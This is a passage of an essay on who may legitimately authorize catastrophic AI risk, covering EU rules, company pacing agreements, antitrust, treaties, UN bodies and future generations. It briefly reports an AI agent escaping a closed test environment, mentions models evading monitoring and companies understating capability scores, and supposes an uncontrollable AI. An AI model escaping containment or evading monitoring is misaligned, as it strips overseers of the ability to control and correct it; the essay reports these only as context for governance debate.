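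Khlaaf and Myers West also treat existential risk as a speculative idea that technologists use, together with talk of an arms race, to excuse rapid deployment and weaker standards. Some companies do argue that they must build dangerous systems before worse rivals do. But by late 2026 the same fear was leading Amodei and Altman to call for slower development. It could still lead technologists to set the limits for everybody, whether loose or strict.

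Their remedy is for civil society, legislatures and courts to agree on how many deaths and hazards are acceptable. They reject tests of "general" safety and want engineers to judge each system against such a threshold for a particular use. That suits an AI system that selects military targets, but it is less helpful for a model that could cause a catastrophe outside any use its buyers intended. They concede that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, which leaves open who should set the limits in the meantime.

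### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's interim answer is its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which describes one way to comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sorts each danger into tiers, decides which tiers are acceptable, and allows a margin for error. If a model's risks are unacceptable by those criteria, the company must reduce them before releasing it. The company also sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules, a report on each model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

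This arrangement is like having each power company write its own safety goal and the NRC check the reasoning. It makes some sense, because officials in 2025 did not know enough to write a good common limit, and they can learn by comparing AI companies' submissions. Companies can challenge the Commission's fines and recalls at the EU's Court of Justice.

The chain of authorization is weakest at the regulator. The European Parliament gave the Commission a mandate to control systemic risk without saying how much risk should remain, and the Code leaves that decision to the companies. The AI Office can object to a company's decision, but its failure to object is neither a licence nor consent. Because the companies' reports are mostly confidential, Europeans also cannot tell how much risk the companies or the Office considered acceptable. The Office could fix much of this by proposing a minimum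 standard, inviting comments, and publishing its reasons, as the NRC did.

### A limit agreed between companies

The companies could also set limits together, without waiting for a regulator. Amodei had called for a slowdown in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it.

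OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and a better model has a lower one. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The scores help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

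Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity. One is that it measures only pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on overall ability, 137 to 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

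Kaplan also thinks a company could very easily make its perplexity look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He would also track a finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

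Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts he can assume, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

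A better measure would still leave open who should choose the limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They did say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company may sincerely fear the danger and still profit from a rule that keeps its rivals behind.

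### The antitrust suit

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions objected for a different reason, saying that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. On 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, on behalf of subscribers across the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay, the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

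The claim has an obvious weakness, because a company can publicly say that the industry should slow down without agreeing to do it. A company can also delay a model on its own. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI paused work on its strongest models because an AI agent had escaped a closed test environment. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to do this. The law becomes a problem when rivals promise one another to hold back, and those promises are what make a common limit attractive to a company that fears losing ground.

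Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify its ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous, and that it should take such arguments to Congress. Thompson would have reason to agree, because private companies that decide together how fast a technology should advance make a public decision without involving the public, even if they decide well.

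Amodei saw the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside the antitrust laws. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The subscribers object to a private deal, not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if such deals controlled its safety.

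The American nuclear industry combines inspection by peers with public regulation. After Three Mile Island, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors grade every American nuclear plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute criticized Peach Bottom's managers for years with little effect before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant. Engineers from rival companies could see the problems early, but they needed a public regulator to enforce changes.

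AI companies could play a similar part by proposing limits and inspecting one another, while a regulator approved the limits, published its reasons and punished cheating. Until a regulator exists, there is a good case for letting the companies agree to hold back, because refusing a risk takes less authority than accepting one. But a shared limit also permits everything below it. An antitrust waiver would make the agreement legal, but it would not authorize the remaining danger, because Congress has given no American official the power to accept it on the public's behalf.

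## People abroad and people not yet born

About 340 million people live in the United States, roughly 4 percent of the world's 8.3 billion. If Congress voted openly to accept a catastrophic AI risk, the other 96 percent would face the same risk without being represented in the vote. Even if the European Union and China also approved the risk for their own people, most of the world would still be left out.

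| Who approves | Population | Share of the world | Share left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 340 million | 4% | 96% |
| European Union | 450 million | 5% | 95% |
| China | 1.4 billion | 17% | 83% |
| All three | 2.2 billion | 26% | 74% |

Adding India to all three would still leave out about 56 percent. Even these figures overstate how many people are included, because they count young children, who cannot vote, and everyone in China, where people cannot choose their national government in a competitive election.

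People abroad and people not yet born are potential victims, but Thompson's own rule does not require their consent. The stricter rule behind the first of the five tests requires somebody to speak for them. Political theorists have argued about rules of this kind for decades, mostly in relation to migration, trade and pollution.

### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle got its modern form in 1970, when the American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) quotes an older version from the Roman emperor Justinian's law code: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general rule, but he saw that it could give people abroad a say in a country's government. A friend in Latin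 America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

Fung and Gray take their own example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas uses a gun to fire sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the Earth. Some places get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if every American voter supported him, people in the path of the storms would have no democratic way to object, so in the novel their governments send spies and soldiers. An AI executive is in much the same position, because he may be breaking no law at home while his actions change the prospects of people everywhere.

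In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asked what the principle would require. Suppose a government has to put an airport either north or south of a city, and the noise will affect the people on whichever side it chooses. A rule that gives votes only to those actually affected is useless, because nobody can draw up the list of voters until the government has decided. People on both sides should vote, because the decision could affect either group.

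But the government could also spend the money on a hospital or on foreign aid, so people who might have gained from those alternatives have an interest too. Somebody also has to decide which alternatives to consider, and that choice could affect almost anybody. Goodin concluded that an ideal democracy would let nearly every person on Earth vote on nearly every decision, wherever it was made. He knew this was impractical, so he suggested that international law could instead require countries to compensate the outsiders they harm.

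Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose. People wanted a rule for drawing boundaries between electorates, and this one implies that ideally there should be no boundaries. It also gives no guidance for when a world vote is impossible. Lagerspetz points out that the largest electorate we can assemble is not necessarily the next best thing. If the United States, the EU and China voted together on AI, they might share an interest that other countries lack, such as owning most of the companies that stand to profit. Their joint approval could then be a poor guide to what everyone else would accept.

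### Everyone coerced

Other theorists would give a say only to people whom a state coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues from this narrower rule that a democracy has no right to control its borders alone. Coercion subjects one person to another's will, so a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through institutions they can take part in. Border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens. A democracy therefore owes foreigners a say in how it runs its borders, or at least in whether it may decide this alone.

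Abizadeh distinguishes this democratic requirement from a weaker liberal one, which a state can meet by acting in ways it could justify to each person. A wise autocrat might meet the liberal requirement without consulting anyone, but democracy requires people to actually take part. An AI company's claim that reasonable people would accept its bet could meet only the liberal requirement.

It is less clear that releasing an AI model coerces anybody, because the company threatens no one, whereas a border guard threatens a migrant with force. The coercion rule might therefore give foreigners a say in American border policy but none in an American licence for a dangerous model, which would be strange. Abizadeh objects to coercion because it takes away people's options and puts them under someone else's will, and he thinks it matters whether people or a natural disaster took the options away. A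 company that knowingly risks the life of a woman in Lagos does not intend to kill her, but if she dies as a result, its choice will have taken away all her options. The reasons behind the coercion rule therefore support giving her a say, even if the rule itself does not.

### Where the boundary is clear

Abizadeh also discusses what the political theorist Frederick Whelan called the boundary problem. Democracy requires the people to decide, but they can't settle who counts as the people by voting, because they would first have to decide who could vote on that question, and so on without end. Most countries avoid this regress by inheriting electorates determined by wars, treaties and where people happened to be born.

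Identifying who is affected is unusually easy when the danger is to everyone on Earth. In the airport case, the list of affected people depended on which site the government chose. If a model could cause human extinction, everyone alive has an interest in whether the company releases it, and the list is the same whatever the company decides. Goodin's conclusion is quite reasonable here, though it sounds absurd for an airport. Lagerspetz worries that a large electorate lets people with little at stake outvote those with a great deal. With extinction, everyone has a great deal at stake, though a child stands to lose more years than an old man.

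Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or possibly affected for the principle to include them. If the chance of catastrophe is one percent, the model will probably kill nobody, so a rule that counted only probable effects would exclude everyone. That seems wrong, because people care about a one percent chance of death and would pay to avoid it. The principle should include anyone exposed to a serious chance of harm, but not everyone who could conceivably be affected.

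The boundary is clear only for worldwide dangers, and only for people alive today. If a model could help terrorists release nerve gas in a subway, the people at risk might live in any large city, but farmers in Mongolia would face little risk.

### Thompson's moral constituents

Thompson wrote about foreigners in *Democratic Theory and Global Society* (1999). *Searching for a Better World Order* (Stock 2004) quotes the essay at length and criticizes it. Thompson worried about a "problem of many majorities", which arises when several groups can each claim democratic authority and nothing determines whose claim comes first. For example, one group may want to develop a rain forest while another wants to preserve it. He thought adding regional and global authorities would make this problem worse and weaken citizens' control, so he preferred to improve existing states.

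AI gives the problem an extreme form. Suppose 60 percent of Americans would accept a certain risk and 60 percent of everyone else would refuse it. If we count everyone as a voter, those in favour number

0.6 × 340 million + 0.4 × 7,960 million ≈ 3,390 million,

or about 41 percent of the world. There is a majority for the risk in the United States and a majority against it on Earth, and the company cannot satisfy both. With a rain forest, two majorities could divide the land. They cannot divide an extinction risk, so if either majority's approval is enough, the other has to live with the danger.

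Thompson's remedy was to make officials answer to voters and also to "moral constituents", meaning everyone whom their decisions bind, in law or in fact. A country could hold forums in which representatives of foreigners put their case, or even appoint a "Tribune for non-citizens". But he did not include everyone a decision might affect, because most foreigners do not take part in the "scheme of cooperation" from which the state's rights and obligations arise.

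Stock finds that limit troubling because people in isolated or collapsed states belong to few schemes of cooperation, so they may be moral constituents only of their own failed governments. He also expects the tribune to have only token power, and thinks Thompson compares states as they could be with international organizations as they are.

A tribune could still do some good. If the Commerce Department had to hear her before licensing a model, the tribune could ask why its risk assessment ignored countries with weak hospitals, and publish the answer. The woman in Lagos would then have an advocate in Washington, though not one who could refuse on her behalf, because Thompson asks officials to consider their moral constituents but doesn't require their consent. He probably couldn't ask for more without giving up his view that states should keep control.

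### Treaties

Countries usually give consent through treaties. If nearly every government ratified a treaty that limited the total risk from AI, the treaty would cover far more of the world than any act of Congress could. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows that governments can limit a danger they impose on one another. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout declined, although France and China did not sign and continued testing.

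The Council of Europe, a human rights organization larger than the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), it is the first binding international treaty on the dangers of AI, but it does not specifically address existential risk. Governments that join promise to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they do not take a position on what chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

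A treaty with a numerical limit would fix that but leave two gaps. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a country that has not consented to it, so approval by 150 governments would not count as approval by the others. Many governments that did consent could not claim to speak for their people. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72 percent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. That figure includes India, which many people would still call a democracy, though the institute considers its elections unfair. Without India, the share is still more than half.

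Under international law, an autocrat can bind his country by signing an agreement, because governments need to know with whom they can make agreements. But his signature does not mean that his subjects have consented. Suppose a dictator accepted a two percent risk of extinction in exchange for cheap access to the best models. His subjects could fairly say that two other parties had bargained over their lives. If he refused the risk, they would have much less to complain about, even though they had not chosen him.

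### The United States and China

A treaty on frontier AI would matter little without the United States and China, which have most of the leading companies. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

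Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

The talks could make everyone safer. If a Chinese model escaped from its developer, a phone call to Washington might prevent a disaster or a dangerous misunderstanding. But the talks offer very little as a way to authorize risk. Neither government has published a mandate for the dialogue, a limit on risk, or a procedure for refusing it. The two countries have about 21 percent of the world's people. If their governments did agree on an acceptable chance of extinction, the other 79 percent would be exposed to a risk they had not agreed to.

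### The United Nations

The United Nations includes almost every country, and in August 2025 its General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommended them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and its mandate excludes military AI.

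Governments, companies and campaigners discuss the panel's findings at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The chairs summarize the discussion, but the Dialogue cannot license a model, fine anyone or order a company to stop.

The panel could improve any future decision by giving poor countries an independent account of the danger, which most could not produce themselves. But its members have no authority to accept that danger. They are scientists appointed by governments, and their rules forbid them even to recommend a policy.

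The General Assembly would be a doubtful authorizer. Each country has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same say as India. The smallest two-thirds of members together have less than a tenth of the world's population. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are also only recommendations. The Security Council can bind countries, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could block a decision about its own companies.

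A UN body did once let a powerful country keep endangering people who had asked the UN to stop it. After the Second World War, the UN placed the Marshall Islands in the Pacific under American trusteeship. The United States tested 67 nuclear bombs there between 1946 and 1958. In March 1954 the largest of them covered inhabited atolls in fallout, and Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the tests immediately. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended that the Americans take precautions if they considered further tests necessary for world peace and security, and the tests continued for four more years.

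The Council had a formal duty to the islanders, heard their objection and acted under international law. It had almost everything a world authority on AI might have, except that the islanders had not chosen it and could not overrule it.

### A hundred people chosen by lottery

A randomly chosen assembly could represent people whose governments don't represent them. In 2021 a group of researchers and campaigners organized a Global Assembly on climate change. They picked 100 places at random, giving densely populated areas a better chance, and local organizations recruited candidates near each one. A lottery then chose one person from each place. The members met online, heard from experts and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, though no government had promised to follow it.

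Unlike voters, the members of an assembly on AI would have time to learn about the risk, could see confidential evidence, and would include farmers from India and market traders from Nigeria in roughly the right proportions. But 100 people are too few for a decision of this importance. If 55 percent of the world would refuse a risk, a perfectly random assembly of 100 would still have about a 13 percent chance of containing a majority in favour. With 1,000 members, the chance falls below one in 1,000.

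It is harder to say whether they could consent for anybody else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting such assemblies decide would require everyone outside them to defer blindly. The members may resemble the rest of us at first, but they learn and change their minds, and we have no reason to think we would agree with them afterwards. Hélène Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of taking part, which elections do not. She adds that an assembly needs some form of majority approval before it can make legitimate decisions.

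The Canadian province of British Columbia obtained something like that approval. In 2004 it asked an assembly of randomly chosen citizens to consider a new voting system. After meeting for months, the assembly recommended one, and the province put it to a referendum. About 58 percent voted for it, short of the required 60 percent, so the old system stayed. Most voters had not studied electoral systems, but they could still reject what the assembly proposed.

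A global version could answer much of Lafont's objection. A large assembly would examine the evidence and propose a limit on the total risk, and people in every country would then vote on it. This is probably the most promising design for worldwide authorization of AI risk. It would still depend on autocracies holding honest votes, and on the United States and China complying if voters refused. Neither condition holds today, and the assembly's organizers can't bring either about.

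### A duty to regulate

International law may already protect people abroad in another way. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They begin with the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when an activity might cause serious and irreversible harm. They contend that this has become a general principle of international law and now extends to any existential risk. They also argue from human rights law that states must protect the right to life as well as refrain from killing, and so must regulate private companies that might endanger life.

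The argument has some support in other areas. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and much of that harm falls on people in other countries. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle requires. Such a claim would also be hard to bring against the two most important countries. The United States has ratified the main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but denies that it applies outside American territory. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

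Even if the argument succeeds, a duty to regulate does not give a country permission to take whatever risk remains. A country could pass strict laws, enforce them well, and still leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. It would have done what the law required, and foreigners could no longer accuse it of negligence, but they still would not have agreed to that risk. The duty mostly strengthens the case against governments that do nothing, because under it their inaction wrongs people abroad whether or not harm follows.

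Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports a stronger moral claim, that building superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity is an impermissible imposition. If consent from all of humanity means that every person must agree, then any one of eight billion people could veto the project. If it means a fair collective decision, no existing institution can deliver one.

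### People who cannot vote

About 130 million people are born every year. At that rate, another 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, and those alive today would make up only about 6 percent of the combined total. Human extinction would prevent those births, and a lasting loss of human control would affect how those people live.

Future people cannot vote, and nobody can vote as their representative in the ordinary sense. Lagerspetz argues that representation is a form of participation only when the people represented can authorize whoever speaks for them. A spokesman for the unborn may improve a decision, but he cannot consent on their behalf. Living foreigners could in principle choose a representative, so a better institution might one day solve the problem for them, but no institution could solve it for people who do not yet exist.

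It is also hard to say which future people have a complaint. A major new technology changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Within a few generations, almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed if the company had delayed its release. Suppose a woman in 2150 lives under an AI system that no human can control or switch off. She cannot easily claim the release made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit gave it its best-known treatment. *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes one solution, which is to give rights to future persons as a type, whoever they turn out to be. On this view, the release wrongs the woman because it leaves whoever lives in 2150 without control over their own society.

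That answer works less well for extinction. If everybody dies, no one will be alive in 2150 to have rights, so it is doubtful that the company would have wronged any future person, though it would have wronged the eight billion people it killed. The loss of all later generations may be far worse than those deaths, but it is a loss of something valuable rather than a wrong to particular people who had not given permission. The demand for future people's consent therefore applies most clearly to catastrophes that some of them would live through.

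### Trustees for the future

Thompson proposed a way to protect future citizens without pretending that they could vote. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), he argues that democracies are biased towards the present. People prefer quick benefits to distant ones, and politicians respond to existing voters and want results before the next election. Many countries also favour the old over the young. Some of the damage, such as a ruined atmosphere, cannot be undone, so we cannot rely on future people being richer and able to look after themselves.

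He thinks present citizens should act as trustees for future citizens, but only of the democratic process itself. We do not know what people will want in 200 years, so a trustee who tried to promote their whole welfare would have to guess. We can be fairly sure, though, that they will need a way to decide together what they want. Present citizens should therefore leave their successors at least as much capacity to govern themselves as citizens have now. Thompson compares this to John Locke's rule that someone who takes land for himself must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

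An independent commission or citizens' assembly would watch over this capacity. Thompson partly models this body on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who stood outside ordinary politics and could intervene for people without a voice. If a government act seriously threatened future democracy, his trustees could suspend it until a court reviewed it. They could also demand that a government justify any damage to future citizens' capacities in a "posterity impact statement". Thompson wants international trustees too, because today's borders will matter less the further ahead we look. A descendant of today's Nigerians is as likely as anyone to be a citizen of whatever state exists in North America in 500 years.

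Thompson admits that nobody in the future could hold these trustees to account. The trustees will be dead by the time their constituents are born. He hopes that the duties of the role, public expectations and a wish to be remembered well will keep them honest. Real institutions of this kind have a mixed record. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but has no veto. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Living politicians can easily remove a trustee who annoys them on behalf of future people.

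### What a trustee could accept

Thompson's trustees could reasonably accept many burdens on behalf of future citizens. They might let the government borrow money for a railway, or change the electoral system, because later citizens could repay the debt or change the system back. AI could strengthen future democracy by helping citizens understand complicated laws. Trustees would have no reason to oppose a model just because it transformed the economy.

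Trustees for future citizens would exist to prevent a lasting loss of human control, which those citizens could not vote to reverse. Such a loss would destroy the one thing the trustees are supposed to protect, future citizens' power to reverse decisions. Extinction would destroy it too, by leaving no citizens. Rost explains that, according to fiduciary theory, people need not choose who acts for them, but the arrangement must remain revocable. A trustee who accepted an irreversible loss would give away her beneficiaries' power to revoke anything.

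Trustees need not reject every risk of such a loss, since refusing may be risky too. A doctor may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who will probably die otherwise. If humanity faced a three percent chance of permanent disaster without a new AI system and a one percent chance with it, a trustee for the future should prefer the lower risk. The AI companies' best argument, that careless rivals will build the technology anyway, has this form.

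But if waiting would make the operation safer, the doctor may not operate just because she is in a hurry. Amodei himself thinks that waiting could make AI safer. People alive today have a serious reason not to wait, because some of them will die of diseases that AI might have cured. For people born in 2150, it makes almost no difference whether the cure arrived in 2030 or 2032. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an extreme version of this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), arguing that for someone who wants only to maximize total happiness over all time, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

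A trustee for future people should be more willing to wait than someone with cancer, whether or not we accept Bostrom's calculations. If waiting is possible and makes the technology safer, she should ask for it. If she believes waiting is impossible, she may recommend the less dangerous course, but she would be judging what is best for people who never appointed her. They would be entitled to ask whether the companies and governments of the time had really tried to wait.

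## What follows if nobody can authorize the risk

No existing body can authorize a catastrophic AI risk on behalf of everyone who would bear it, and even a good trustee for the future could only recommend the less dangerous course. This may mean that the companies have to stop, or that authorization was the wrong thing to demand, since nobody can give it.

### Waiting for permission

On the strictest view, nobody may take the risk until somebody can authorize it. Häggström comes close to this view in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks it reasonable to ask for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, though he does not insist on everyone's agreement. Nobody can yet hold such a vote, so even this standard amounts to a ban for now.

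Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, reject an absolute rule of this kind for solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They argue that good enough reasons can override the need for consent from states and their citizens. This is surely true of consent in general. A port can quarantine a sailor with a deadly infection even if he refuses. But the officers who confine him cannot claim that he consented, and they may owe him compensation for his lost wages. An AI company with strong enough reasons might likewise be right to go ahead without consent, and it would then have dirty hands of the usual kind.

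In *Who May Geoengineer II*, Smith would let some actors use geoengineering without a world authority's permission, because he thinks rivalry between powerful countries makes such an authority unlikely. These actors must represent people who suffer serious climate injustice, be largely innocent of causing it, and be able to speak legitimately for its victims. Their geoengineering must also succeed. The Marshall Islands might meet the other conditions but could not carry out the geoengineering, while the rich countries that could do so have the weakest claim to permission.

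AI has the same mismatch. A country that loses many children to malaria might have a good claim to run some risk for better medicine, but it cannot build a frontier model. The companies that can build one do not speak for those children's parents. Even if the country hired a company to act for it, they would endanger other equally poor countries, which might disagree.

The ban is therefore plausible as a strong presumption. To rebut it, a company would have to show that waiting would expose the same people to a greater danger, and that there was no time to ask them.

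### The executive as martyr

On Thompson's later view, a decision without democratic legitimacy is an abuse of power rather than a dilemma, so the executive could not claim tragic necessity. This seems right for an executive who hides test results from a regulator or lobbies to keep the regulator weak. It is too harsh for one who asks for a regulator with the power to refuse and does not get it. Unlike an official who bypasses parliament, this executive has not ignored a body that could have decided, because there is no world parliament.

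Even the better executive has reason to distrust his own sense of tragedy. Hall (2026) argues in *Seductions of Power* that the theory of dirty hands is flattering to leaders because it presents them as martyrs who ruin themselves for everyone else. He draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought vanity was the mortal enemy of good politics because power lets people feel that they hold "the spokes of the wheel of history". A leader who hopes to get credit for a great good will probably be a poor judge of whether it requires a great wrong. Hall also cites the writer Ariel Dorfman's observation that torturers usually see themselves as guardians of the common good. Hall accepts that such a wrong may really be necessary, but thinks a responsible leader will be extremely reluctant to believe that it is.

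Häggström sees this danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei ends by assuring readers that humanity can win and has "no time to lose". Häggström thinks Amodei sees himself as a kind of superhero. By September Amodei was asking for a slowdown, so the complaint about "full speed ahead" no longer fits him well. Hall's warning still applies, because Amodei continues to judge for himself what pace is slow enough.

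### Bombs and carbon

Some people will reply that governments already endanger the world without its consent. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a large nuclear war could starve people on every continent. Industrial countries have burned coal and oil for two centuries without asking the Marshall Islanders, whose land rising seas may cover. If AI companies need the world's permission, so did these countries, and almost every powerful state has been acting without authority for generations.

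This may mean that the acts are wrong, whereas the objector concludes that the standard is wrong. In 1880 no country let women vote in national elections, and almost nobody now thinks this shows that governments did not need women's consent. There is also good evidence that people object to these dangers. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed country has joined it. Nearly every country has joined the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tolerates five nuclear powers but commits them to pursue disarmament, so joining it shows conditional acceptance at most.

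The standard also rules out less than the objector suggests. It applies only to grave dangers, so a bus passenger does not need the world's approval for her share of the exhaust, although a government might need it for its energy policy. And a country that should never have built nuclear weapons may still be right not to give them up immediately, if disarming unilaterally would make war more likely.

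An AI company is creating a danger, so its position is closer to President Truman's when he decided whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme, and two of its members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". Truman ordered the work in January 1950, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one first. Whether or not he was right, his decision shows only that governments take such risks, not that anyone abroad had given them permission.

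### What informed people would accept

A company might instead say that people would agree to the risk if they understood it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives the best support for this claim, although it is about what is good for people, not what they consent to. Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with heart disease considering a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually.

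His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

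That figure is an average, and Bostrom acknowledges that the best timing differs between people. Suppose the technology would give everyone 20 more years. A woman of 80 who expects to live nine more years gains from a launch if the risk is below 1 − 9/29, or 69 percent. Her great-grandson, who expects 70 more, gains only if the risk is below 1 − 70/90, or 22 percent. If the actual risk is 40 percent, launching would raise her life expectancy and lower his.

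Before anyone could say what people would accept, they would have to know the risk with and without the new system, how quickly waiting would reduce it, and who would receive the benefits. They would also have to agree on how to compare a longer life with an early death, and on how much their children and later generations matter. Bostrom's later models adjust for some of this, for example by valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth, but he leaves future generations for another paper. Häggström thinks most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would not even name one percent and would find the question absurd.

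The comparison with surgery also counts against the companies. A surgeon who operates on a conscious adult without asking has wronged her, even if the operation was her best chance. A commenter on the forum LessWrong noticed that Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the patient's preferences and has a social planner decide when to operate.

Hypothetical consent is useful when nobody can ask the person, as with an unconscious patient. Otherwise it is only a prediction or an argument. Even if a man would have sold his car for $5,000 yesterday, his neighbour may not take it today and leave the money on the doorstep. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one.

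In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong warns that anyone who insists on explicit consent is relying on a particular ideal of political order and ought to defend it. Thompson's argument relies on such an ideal because it assumes that power should come from the people who live under it. Someone who prefers rule by wise experts will be less troubled by the lack of consent.

### If the gamble pays off

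The companies may hope that success will settle whether they were right to take the risk. Suppose that by 2050 AI has cured most cancers and killed nobody. Many people would be glad that the companies went ahead, and it would seem pedantic to tell them that nobody had authorized the risk.

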